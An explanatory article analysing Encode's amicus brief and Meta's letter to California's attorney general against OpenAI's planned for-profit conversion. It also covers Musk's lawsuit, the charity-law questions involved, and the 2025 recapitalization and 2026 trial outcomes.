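# Encode's court brief and Meta's letter against OpenAI's for-profit conversion

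## What did OpenAI plan to change, and who could stop it?

OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control in 2019. In December 2024 it published a plan for a conversion in which the nonprofit would give up control of the business in exchange for shares. Two outsiders tried to stop the conversion that month by persuading officials who, unlike them, had the power to block it. Encode, a youth-led advocacy group, filed a brief in the federal court in Oakland where Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was already suing the company. Meta, the owner of Facebook and a competitor in AI, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. OpenAI revised the plan in May 2025, and the nonprofit kept formal control under the recapitalization that OpenAI completed that October.

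### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In its first years, OpenAI had no products and relied on donations. OpenAI (2024) reported that it received $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits and discounts from large technology companies. Its leaders then concluded that the most advanced AI would need ever more computing power. By 2019, they estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion, far more than they could raise from donors.

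OpenAI (2019) announced a capped-profit subsidiary that could offer stakes to investors and employees, with a ceiling on what each stake could pay out. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Any return beyond the ceiling belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds.

The 2019 rules also gave the nonprofit's board control of the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in it at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake." Fortune (2024) noted that investors would have received none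 of the financial benefits of AGI itself if OpenAI built it.

### The plan of December 2024

OpenAI published its plan on its website on December 27, 2024. The capped-profit subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) under Delaware law, with ordinary shares. A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's mission would be the stated benefit. This duty is looser than the 2019 one, which put the charter ahead of investors' interests whenever the two conflicted.

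The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC at a value set by independent financial advisers. The nonprofit would then hire its own leadership and staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI promised that it would be one of the best-resourced nonprofits in history.

OpenAI wrote little about control in the post. It said the PBC "will run and control OpenAI's operations and business," in a passage about equipping each arm to do its part, but did not say that the nonprofit would lose control. In substance, the charity would give up its authority over how OpenAI builds AI in exchange for money to spend on other good causes. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. That is a fair description of the 2019 rules, though OpenAI had presented putting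 the mission before investors as the purpose of those rules.

How much the nonprofit should get depended on what it was giving up. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* quoted Michael Labriola, a partner at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, who thought that removing the charity's control would significantly raise OpenAI's value to investors. If so, control is an asset separate from the nonprofit's claim on future profits, and the charity might expect payment for both. The experts Transformer consulted disagreed on whether the law required this. In its post, OpenAI promised a fair valuation of the nonprofit's interest in the for-profit but did not mention a price for control.

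### Money with a deadline

OpenAI justified the change by saying that it needed much more capital and that investors wanted conventional shares. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, then the largest venture capital deal on record. According to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), the investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not complete its change to a for-profit structure within two years. Transformer reported that repayment would carry 9% interest. If that rate is annual, OpenAI would owe about $7.8 billion after two years. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, cited projections for 2024 of $3.7 billion in revenue and a loss of about $5 billion, so OpenAI could not have repaid the investors from its earnings.

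heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* described the investment as bonds that would convert into shares. It reported that if OpenAI missed the deadline, the holders could try to negotiate a larger block of shares instead of demanding their money back. The realistic threat to OpenAI may have been giving up more shares for the same money, rather than suddenly having to repay it.

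OpenAI's lawyers later told Bonta, in OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that many potential investors had declined to take part in recent rounds because the structure did not offer traditional, easily understood equity, and that those who did invest had made near-term structural changes a condition. They added that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025, and Google $75 billion. In *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Musk's lawyers, Toberoff and Parkkinen (2024), called the October round oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more than OpenAI would take. Both accounts can be true, since investors may have been more willing to put in money because OpenAI had promised to convert.

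OpenAI did need capital. The deadline is a weaker argument, because OpenAI had agreed to it. It took billions of dollars on the understanding that its structure would change, before the state officials who supervise charities had approved any change. The next round was larger and had a similar condition. NBC Philadelphia reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank would cut its share from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI failed to convert.

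### Musk's lawsuit and the injunction test

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 and started a competing company, xAI, in 2023. He first sued OpenAI in San Francisco state court in early 2024, dropped that case, and filed again in federal court in August. By November the complaint in *Musk v. Altman* had grown to 26 claims, with Microsoft among the defendants and xAI among the plaintiffs. According to Local News Matters, the claims ranged from antitrust and racketeering to the transfer of charitable assets from the nonprofit to its for-profit subsidiaries.

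Musk's relevant claim was that his donations of more than $44 million had created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use given property only for a stated charitable purpose. He argued that he gave the money because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, had promised him that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit working for the public good. If his gifts had created a trust on those terms, OpenAI's leaders could not turn what the gifts had paid for into a business run for private profit.

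No contract or gift document set out such terms, so Musk relied mostly on emails, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reviewed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In September 2017, annoyed by talk of a for-profit structure, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI "until you have made a firm commitment to stay." Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk's lawyers stressed that Musk then gave at least $10.3 million more in cash. OpenAI answered that Musk had attached no binding conditions to his gifts, and it produced evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

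A trial was a long way off, and OpenAI might have converted before it began. On November 29, 2024, Musk therefore asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops an action until the case is decided. His motion sought four prohibitions. One would have barred any step toward converting the nonprofit to a for-profit enterprise, or transferring its material assets, while the lawsuit ran. The others concerned agreements discouraging investors from funding rivals such as xAI, overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft, and business deals in which the defendants had a personal stake. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that unwinding a finished conversion would be extremely costly and complex for everyone, including OpenAI's new investors. According to a later filing by OpenAI (2026), Musk also argued that winter that the company had not received proper approvals from the attorneys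 general of California and Delaware and might never get them.

Courts grant such orders rarely, because the winner gets much of what he wants before anyone has tested the evidence. The person asking must show four things:

- he is likely to win the case in the end;
- without the order he is likely to suffer irreparable harm, meaning harm that a later judgment could not put right;
- the balance of hardships favors him, so that he would lose more without the order than the other side would lose with it;
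- the order would serve the public interest.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind federal courts in California, applies these factors on a sliding scale, so a strong showing on one can offset a weaker showing on another. A plaintiff who cannot prove that he will probably win may still get an injunction if he raises serious questions about the merits and the hardships tip sharply in his favor. But he must also show that irreparable harm is likely and that the order would serve the public, and his case must have at least a fair chance of success or raise questions serious enough to need litigation.

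Encode had no first-hand knowledge of what Altman promised Musk. Its brief addressed how the conversion would affect the public, a natural argument for an outsider because it did not require that knowledge.

### Who may speak for a charity's assets

A company's shareholders can sue its directors for mismanagement, but a charity has no shareholders. It exists to benefit the public, or in OpenAI's case all of humanity, and a court could not cope if every beneficiary had the right to sue. American states therefore give the attorney general the job of suing directors who mismanage a charity.

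California Government Code section 12598 gives the attorney general primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts and protecting charities' assets. The attorney general's slide presentation, *Attorney General’s Supervision of Charities, Charitable Trusts, and Professional Fundraisers*, cites a 1964 California Supreme Court decision to explain that the office has this role because usually nobody else is willing to take on a lawsuit or able to represent the public properly in one. According to the same slides, there are 109,287 registered charities. With that many to supervise, the office has to choose which to examine, so a letter about a particular charity can be useful even if its sender has no legal rights in the matter.

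Delaware had a say because OpenAI incorporated its nonprofit there. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation normally governs how a corporation runs itself. Toberoff and Parkkinen argued that California makes an exception for charities that Californians organize and operate in California, citing a 1978 appeals court ruling. In their letter to Bonta, OpenAI's lawyers declined to argue the point, saying that the company was cooperating with both states' attorneys general. In practice, OpenAI needed both of them not to block the plan.

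The two officials' leverage over OpenAI's business depended on the nonprofit's control of it, which the conversion would remove. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, explained this in a letter to them. They had authority over the nonprofit board's decisions, and the nonprofit had full management control of the business, so they could protect the mission inside the business itself. If the nonprofit had become only a shareholder with a grants program, the officials would still have supervised the grants program but would have lost that leverage over the business.

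Private people can sue over charitable assets only in narrow cases. One exception in California covers anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets, or a reversionary interest, which is a right to get them back. Musk relied partly on this exception. His lawyers cited the case of a donor who gave $1 million for a professorship at the University of California, Los Angeles, with conditions on who could hold it. A state appeals court allowed the donor to sue when the university allegedly broke those conditions. A separate rule on self-dealing by directors lets the charity itself and its members, directors and officers sue if the attorney general joins the case.

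Even Musk could use only one of those exceptions. In March 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California accepted, for the purposes of his motion, that a donor in his position could sue over the alleged trust. It dismissed his self-dealing claim because he was no longer a member of the nonprofit. Encode and Meta had given OpenAI nothing and had never held a seat there, so neither exception applied to them.

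Someone shut out in this way can ask to become a relator, a private person the attorney general allows to sue on the public's behalf. The relator brings the case, but the attorney general decides whether it can start and keeps ultimate control of it. Musk applied, and Bonta's office turned him down in April 2025.

Filing as an amicus requires less than being a party to a case, but it also gives the filer less power. The term is short for *amicus curiae*, "friend of the court," and an amicus brief is a written argument given to a court by someone who is not a party. It can point the judge to law, facts or consequences that the parties have neglected. An amicus cannot add claims, call witnesses, settle the case or appeal the result, and a federal trial judge may refuse to accept the brief. Public officials also file amicus briefs. Law360 lists one from Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen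 Jennings, among the filings in Musk's case.

### The order of events

Meta wrote its letter two weeks before OpenAI published the plan on December 27. Musk's motion and reports on the October funding round had already made the outline public, but not the details.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 29, 2024 | Musk asks the federal court for a preliminary injunction |
| December 12, 2024 | Meta writes to Bonta |
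| December 27, 2024 | OpenAI publishes its plan for the conversion |
| December 27, 2024 | Encode asks the court to accept its amicus brief |

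## What did Encode tell the court, and how did the court answer?

On December 27, 2024, Encode offered the court a seven-page brief on one part of the injunction test, the public interest. In its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Encode described itself as a network of more than 1,000 volunteers in 40 countries who want younger people to have a say in how AI affects society. It worked on deepfakes, children's online safety and the oversight of algorithmic weapons, and had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest AI companies take precautions against catastrophic risks.

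Encode backed only Musk's request to stop the conversion and took no position on the other three requests in his motion. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Encode also certified that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that nobody except Encode and its lawyers had paid for it. OpenAI later suspected otherwise and subpoenaed the group in 2025.

### Safety as a public interest

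The Ninth Circuit held in *Stormans v. Selecky* (2009) that when an injunction could affect people beyond the parties, the public interest bears on whether a court should grant it. Encode therefore began by arguing that the public has an interest in safe AI. It first cited a one-sentence statement, signed by Altman, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Encode added that the judge could accept the point without believing that AI might cause extinction, because AI was already causing harm through biased algorithms, disinformation and lost jobs.

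It also cited two polls. In late 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 10% felt more excited than concerned. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% of voters thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe. In the same poll, 70% agreed with a sentence almost identical to the one Altman had signed.

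The polls are good evidence that Americans worry about AI, but as Encode reported them, they did not cover whether a charity should control an AI company, which was the question in court. Showing that the public had a stake in safe AI was the easy part of Encode's argument, since OpenAI was unlikely to deny it. Encode still had to show that safety depended on OpenAI's corporate form.

### A legal duty to humanity

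Encode based that connection on the duties of a charity's directors. In *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets." A lower Delaware court added in 2014 that a charity's board owes fiduciary duties, the law's strictest duties of loyalty and care, to the charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI wrote in its charter that its primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. Encode argued that Delaware law already imposed such a duty on OpenAI's board, so the statement was more than public relations.

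Section 365(a) of Delaware's corporation code gives the directors of a PBC only the balancing duty. Under section 365(b), the public benefit provisions create no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the stated benefit or is affected by what the company does. Encode concluded that OpenAI's duty to humanity "would evaporate" in the conversion. In its view, an organization legally obliged to ensure the safety of advanced AI would become one that could trade safety off against returns.

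Encode was right that the conversion would loosen the directors' duty, but it overstated how firmly the law already tied that duty to safety. Its evidence came from OpenAI's 2022 tax return, its 2017 registration with California's charity regulator, its charter and its website. The tax return and the registration carry some weight because OpenAI was describing itself to the officials who supervise it. But a charity's formal purpose is in its certificate of incorporation, and the passage that the US District Court for the Northern District of California later quoted from OpenAI's certificate does not mention safety. It says OpenAI's specific purpose is to provide funding for the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which "will benefit the public."

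The wording matters because, according to another line in *Oberly*, an action that clearly threatens a charity's goals or endangers its assets violates the certificate, so the directors have no power to take it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, quoted that line in her own amicus brief. A judge could still infer a commitment to safety from OpenAI's certificate, since a technology that causes a catastrophe does not benefit the public, but directors could dispute an inference far more easily than an explicit promise. The attorneys general of both states addressed safety directly in the terms they negotiated in October 2025.

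Encode's contrast is also weaker on enforcement. An ordinary member of the public cannot sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting humanity under either structure. In a PBC, shareholders are the natural enforcers of the directors' balancing duty, and the nonprofit would have been a large shareholder. An attorney general could in theory have pushed the nonprofit to press the company, but this is a roundabout way to influence a decision about releasing a dangerous model. The public's real loss in the conversion would therefore have been the attorneys general's leverage over the business.

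### Two promises that investors might not like

Encode then discussed two specific safeguards. One was OpenAI's stop-and-assist commitment. In its charter, OpenAI warned that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. Encode asked how a for-profit company that has to seek returns for its investors could legally do this for a competitor, and noted that OpenAI had not explained.

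Encode may have exaggerated the legal obstacle. A public benefit corporation's directors can give weight to its public benefit, which for OpenAI would have been its mission, so they could at least argue that helping a safer rival served it. But they would have much less incentive to help, because they would have to tell holders of ordinary shares with uncapped returns that the company would stop competing. Even under the old structure, the promise to help depended heavily on OpenAI's judgment, because its leaders would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious enough.

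Altman described the other safeguard in an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI published two weeks before Encode's filing in a post about Musk's own past interest in a for-profit OpenAI. Altman wrote that he and his colleagues had seen no other way to raise the capital they needed and still "give the AGI to humanity," and that the capped-profit arrangement "also lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety." Encode pointed out that the nonprofit's board could not do this after the conversion.

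Encode's evidence for this power is a text message, not the agreement that gave it to the board. The message is consistent with the 2019 terms, which put the charter ahead of investors' stakes. It is probably the most useful evidence in the brief, because the stop-and-assist commitment depends on a board choosing to keep its promise, and the power to cancel equity would let a board remove the financial motive for breaking it.

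OpenAI responded mainly by citing its need for capital. At the 2026 trial, its lawyers argued that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder (2026). Together with the December 2024 plan, this is a serious argument. The PBC would keep the mission as its stated benefit, the charity would become very rich, and OpenAI would stay close enough to the front to influence how AGI turns out. A charity could do little to protect people by fully controlling a laboratory that cannot afford computing power.

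But OpenAI's need for capital does not by itself explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI completed the recapitalization in October 2025 with the nonprofit still formally in charge, which suggests that investors were willing to accept a deal without the part of the plan that Encode opposed. The argument from competition is also hard to reconcile with the stop-and-assist commitment, because a company that has raised tens of billions of dollars to keep up with Google will find it harder to promise that it would stop competing.

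### Can a charity sell control?

In the last part of the brief, Encode argued that the nonprofit's control over the business is itself a charitable asset, and used OpenAI's own predictions to argue that nobody could pay enough for it. OpenAI had warned investors to think of their money as something like a donation, because it was hard to know what role money would play in a world with AGI. Altman had told *Wired* that AGI would "get built exactly once." If both statements were true, Encode reasoned, the nonprofit would be giving up control over a unique transformation of society for payment that might soon be worthless.

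This argument is clever and awkward for OpenAI, which could rebut it only by playing down its own predictions. It also has the least legal support of any part of the brief. Encode cited no case or statute for the claim that a charity may not sell control at any price.

Michael Dorff, who directs a business law institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, later told the journalist Garrison Lovely, in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision*, that a charity is supposed to change its purpose only when the original purpose is defunct. The March of Dimes, for example, could move on to other work after vaccination had nearly eradicated polio. OpenAI's purpose is not defunct. Dorff thought that control of a leading AI company suited that purpose uniquely well, so a large sum of money was not equivalent to that control.

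One reply to Dorff is that selling an asset is not the same as changing a charity's purpose. The certificate describes a charity that provides funding for AI research, which a nonprofit could do without controlling a laboratory. OpenAI had made this defense harder by proposing that the nonprofit spend its money on health care, education and science.

Unlike Encode's position, the test Jennings described did not rule out a sale, but it required more than a fair price. Her office would ask whether the conversion impaired the charitable purpose of OpenAI's assets, whether the for-profit company would stick to that purpose, and whether the directors were meeting their duties. Where Delaware's "entire fairness" standard applied, she would also review both the price and the process that produced it.

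Encode's press release quoted two prominent AI researchers who supported its position (Encode, 2024). Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, objected that OpenAI had received tax and other benefits as a nonprofit, and said that letting it tear up its safety promises when they became inconvenient would send "a very bad message" to others in the field. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said that the board was giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk, and with it "its own reason for existing." Both men are experts in AI rather than charity law, and their statements did not appear in the brief.

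### Two briefs accepted, one refused

Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief over OpenAI's objection. She also accepted Jennings's brief, which took no side on the injunction. Jennings told the court that she was reviewing the conversion herself, was still in talks with OpenAI, and would seek changes to the deal or her own injunction if necessary. Musk's lawyers replied that a Delaware official could not protect Musk or xAI, neither of them from Delaware.

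In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees also tried to file a brief, through the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, arguing that the company should stay under the nonprofit. The judge refused, writing that their brief contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal issues.

The judge probably turned away the people who knew the most because of timing. By then she was considering OpenAI's motions to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. Additional facts don't help answer that question. Encode had written about the public interest when she was deciding on an injunction, which required her to weigh it.

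### A "toss-up"

The judge denied the injunction on March 4, 2025. According to Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025), she had predicted the denial at a hearing the month before. On the conversion, the outcome depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust. She found his emails with Altman "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and called the question a "toss-up."

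She then wrote that the other three parts of the test were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first." Preventing a breach of trust would serve the public interest, but only if a trust existed.

This made Encode's brief almost irrelevant. Encode had argued that OpenAI's directors owed a duty to humanity regardless of what anyone had promised Musk. Such a duty would come from charity law, and the attorneys general would enforce it. Musk, however, was suing over a trust that he said his own gifts had created. Even if Encode was right about every safety risk in its brief, that would not make the trust any more likely to exist. The judge did not mention the brief in her order.

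The judge did reach a conclusion similar to Encode's, but she based it on the certificates of incorporation. She accepted that an injunction would benefit the public to the extent that a for-profit structure put the charity's work at risk. She also agreed that using the public's money to pay for a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm." She took that point from Musk's lawyers, who had raised it at the hearing. Hinton had also complained about the tax benefits, but Encode left them out of its brief.

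Commentators disagreed about how close OpenAI had come to losing. Lovely thought the judge had nearly granted the injunction. On his reading, she mainly doubted whether Musk had standing, meaning the right to bring the claim, and she had deliberately signaled that the claim could succeed if someone with standing brought it. The attorneys general plainly had standing, so he saw the order as encouragement to them. Dorff called it "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly. Joseph Grundfest of Stanford Law School was more measured in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025). He took the judge to mean that there might well be a trust and a serious flaw in the plan, but that she needed more evidence.

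Others read the order more narrowly, and the text mostly supports them. The judge accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that Musk could sue. She doubted, as a factual matter, whether a few emails amounted to a binding commitment. Her most sympathetic sentences about the public interest and the balance of hardships begin with "if," and she had to discuss those subjects because they are part of the test. An attorney general who sued over the directors' duties would not need Musk's emails, but this order would not provide a favorable ruling to rely on.

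Lovely was right that the order was bad news for OpenAI. The judge let the trust claim proceed and offered a trial in the fall of 2025, citing the potential for harm "if a conversion contrary to law occurred." She thought the full case would otherwise not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

### The trial of 2026

The trial began in late April 2026, after OpenAI had completed the recapitalization. Musk now wanted hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

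AI safety was central to Encode's argument but had little place in the trial. When Musk's lawyer asked what Russell, one of Musk's witnesses, could discuss on the stand, the judge replied that existential risk was outside the trial's scope. This followed from how she had framed the case a year earlier, since the danger of AGI could not help a jury decide what Altman had promised Musk, or when.

On May 18, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. They therefore did not decide what Altman had promised, either. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely.

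The time limit was three years, according to Fortune (2026). Musk filed his federal case in August 2024, and OpenAI argued, according to The American Bazaar, that any harm to him had happened before 2021. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and never got to the allegations themselves.

The time limit does not affect Encode's objection, which concerned a plan that OpenAI published after Musk had sued. But Encode was not a party to the case, and OpenAI had abandoned that plan a year before the trial. No court has ruled on whether a conversion under the December 2024 plan would have been lawful.

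Musk called the outcome "a calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. The judge had already suggested that an appeal might be difficult, and she said that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding. On May 26, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing for the appeal and for a possible second phase of the case, on his antitrust claims.

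## What did Meta ask California's attorney general to do, and what did he do?

On December 12, 2024, Meta wrote to Bonta and asked him to review OpenAI's planned transaction, pause all of OpenAI's for-profit activity, and examine the assets the nonprofit had already transferred to its business. Meta urged him to act directly, and it also endorsed Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who had joined Musk's lawsuit, as fit to represent Californians in the matter.

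The pause went much further than Encode's request, which covered only the conversion. OpenAI's for-profit arm ran ChatGPT, so a literal pause on for-profit activity would have shut down the products Meta was competing with. Even a long review would have helped Meta, because OpenAI had a two-year deadline to convert.

Bonta's office was already investigating when Meta sent its letter. The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* reported that one of his deputies, Christopher Lamerdin, wrote to OpenAI on December 6, six days before Meta's letter. Lamerdin asked about the restructuring plan, the transfer of assets out of the nonprofit and the value of those assets, and wanted answers by January 8. In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said that his office had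 been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in the spring of 2024.

### Charitable assets and private gain

Meta's main legal argument was that a charity's assets may not be used for private gain. Engadget's *Now Meta is trying to stop OpenAI’s for-profit conversion too* quoted Meta's complaint that OpenAI was "taking and reappropriating assets it built as a charity." The principle is sound, and Lamerdin, in Bonta's office, had already reminded OpenAI that under its own articles of incorporation, its assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose."

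It is less clear which assets the principle covers. Donors paid for OpenAI's early research, but most of its money came later, from investors in the capped-profit subsidiary. By 2024, the charity's main assets were its control over the subsidiary and its claim on future profits. Meta's argument applies to those assets, but it does not make the whole company charitable property.

Meta wrote very little about safety, which was Encode's whole case. The reply from Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, was also about money. He said that under any restructuring the nonprofit would continue to exist and would receive "full value for its current stake in the OpenAI for-profit." That reasonably answers a complaint about misused assets, if the valuation is honest, but it does not address what would happen to the nonprofit's control of the for-profit.

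### Would other startups copy OpenAI?

Meta also warned Bonta that if OpenAI succeeded, others would found companies that were "notionally charitable until they are potentially profitable." Meta argued that people who put money into such a nonprofit would get the same upside as ordinary investors, plus a tax write-off.

This conflates donors with investors. Suppose a donor gives a charity $100 and deducts the gift at 37%, the top federal income tax rate. The deduction saves $37 in tax, so the gift costs $63, and the donor gets no shares. An investor who pays $100 for shares gets no deduction. Someone who does both spends $163 and owns $100 worth of shares, so even after the deduction they are $63 worse off than if they had only invested.

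The charity's own tax exemption is also worth little to a startup before it becomes profitable, because a company that loses money owes no income tax anyway.

OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the tax subsidy was small. If every donor had deducted at 37%, the $137 million in gifts would have cost the Treasury about $51 million. By October 2025, investors valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so one percent of the company was worth about $5 billion, roughly a hundred times that cost.

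Part of Meta's argument still holds, because later investors can gain at the public's expense if the charity's stake is priced too low. If a charity gives up something worth $1,000 for $700, the new owners gain $300 whether or not anyone took a deduction. An organization might also use its charitable status to attract idealistic staff, discounts and public trust, then keep those advantages after converting. Meta made this point when it complained that OpenAI wanted to change its status "while retaining all of the benefits" that had helped it grow.

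However, a proper valuation would fix the underpricing and make the model unattractive to copy, because founders who start an ordinary company do not have to give a large part of it to a charity later. The number of startups that would follow OpenAI therefore depended mostly on the price the attorneys general demanded.

### Other groups wanted the money moved

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, had been writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware since OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman in late 2023. Its co-president, Robert Weissman, wanted nearly the opposite of what Meta wanted. According to The Markup, he argued that OpenAI no longer behaved like a nonprofit, so it should lose that status and operate as a for-profit business, and whoever took control should pay a separate nonprofit a premium for that control. In October 2024 Weissman estimated the premium at $30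 billion or more, about a fifth of OpenAI's valuation then.

California had a precedent for this. Blue Cross of California, a health insurer, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations.

A coalition that included the San Francisco Foundation also petitioned Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits, which would use them for the purposes the coalition believed OpenAI had abandoned. The coalition mentioned public safety in its petition, but the remedy it sought was again a transfer of wealth. Both groups distrusted OpenAI's nonprofit board too much to leave it in charge of the assets, whereas Encode had wanted the board to keep its power.

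Meta offered Bonta a reason to stop the transaction, but the appeals from Public Citizen and the coalition were more useful to him in one respect, because they described what he could demand if it went ahead.

### Bonta turns Musk down

Bonta refused to make Musk and Zilis relators in a decision that his office served on April 14, 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The Star's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that he refused because Musk had not adequately shown that the public would benefit and appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. In February, an investor group led by Musk had made an unsolicited $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

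Musk's lawyer replied the next day that Bonta had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed as it was. This is a weak answer, because Musk was still offering to buy the charity's assets if that structure changed. A relator would have represented the public in a dispute over those assets, and the public would want a high price if they were sold. Musk also owned xAI, which competed with OpenAI.

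Meta endorsed Musk to represent the people of California before he made the bid, but it already knew about his company xAI, which competed with OpenAI, as Meta did. Messages between Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, became public in 2026 and raised further questions about the endorsement.

Bonta's refusal did not settle whether the conversion was lawful. Musk could still sue as a donor, and Bonta kept the authority to represent the public himself.

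### The retreat of May 2025

In early May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributed the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Officials have an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also needed to avoid these two officials' objections more than anyone else's.

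In a May 15 letter to Bonta responding to a petition against the company, OpenAI's lawyers wrote that it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations." They added that Musk was already litigating some of the petition's arguments, and that many of them would fail once the facts were fairly presented.

The attorneys general negotiated over the revised plan during the following months. In late October, both agreed not to object to the recapitalization, subject to conditions. California's are in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and Delaware's are in a separate statement. The table compares the result with what Meta had asked for and what Encode had objected to.

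| Demand or objection | Position after October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta: review the transaction | Both attorneys general did so, and both had started before Meta wrote |
| Meta: pause all for-profit activity | OpenAI's business carried on |
| Meta: examine past transfers of assets | The memorandum contains no findings about them |
| Meta: act directly, and treat Musk and Zilis as fit representatives | Bonta negotiated with OpenAI himself and refused to make them relators |
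| Encode: the legal duty to humanity would disappear | The nonprofit's directors keep it, and the PBC's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security |
| Encode: a for-profit company could not stop and assist a rival | The PBC must publish the charter and use its principles, but the terms set out no procedure for stopping |
| Encode: the board would lose its power to cancel equity for safety | The terms do not mention this power |
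| Encode: no payment could make up for lost control | The nonprofit kept formal control and also received shares |

### A quarter of the company

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Microsoft, employees and other investors hold the rest. Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026.

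Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. Bonta's memorandum relies on OpenAI's representation that the terms were "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" for the nonprofit, and contains no valuation of its own, so the public cannot check from it whether the charity got enough. This matters for the valid part of Meta's argument about copying.

The answer also depends on how large OpenAI becomes. The recapitalization removed the cap on investors' returns, so the nonprofit now gets 26 cents of each dollar above the old cap instead of all of it. If OpenAI is only moderately successful, the nonprofit may well be better off with ordinary shares than with a claim that paid out only after everyone else had reached their cap. If OpenAI builds AGI and earns the enormous sums that the 2019 rules anticipated, the nonprofit has given up most of that money.

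### Who appoints the board

The nonprofit controls the PBC through Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission or sell the company.

Bonta himself has less power. The nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a cut in its own Class N rights. He can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense to study the proposal, but the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he might have to go to court to stop it. The nonprofit's board may also give up all its Class N shares.

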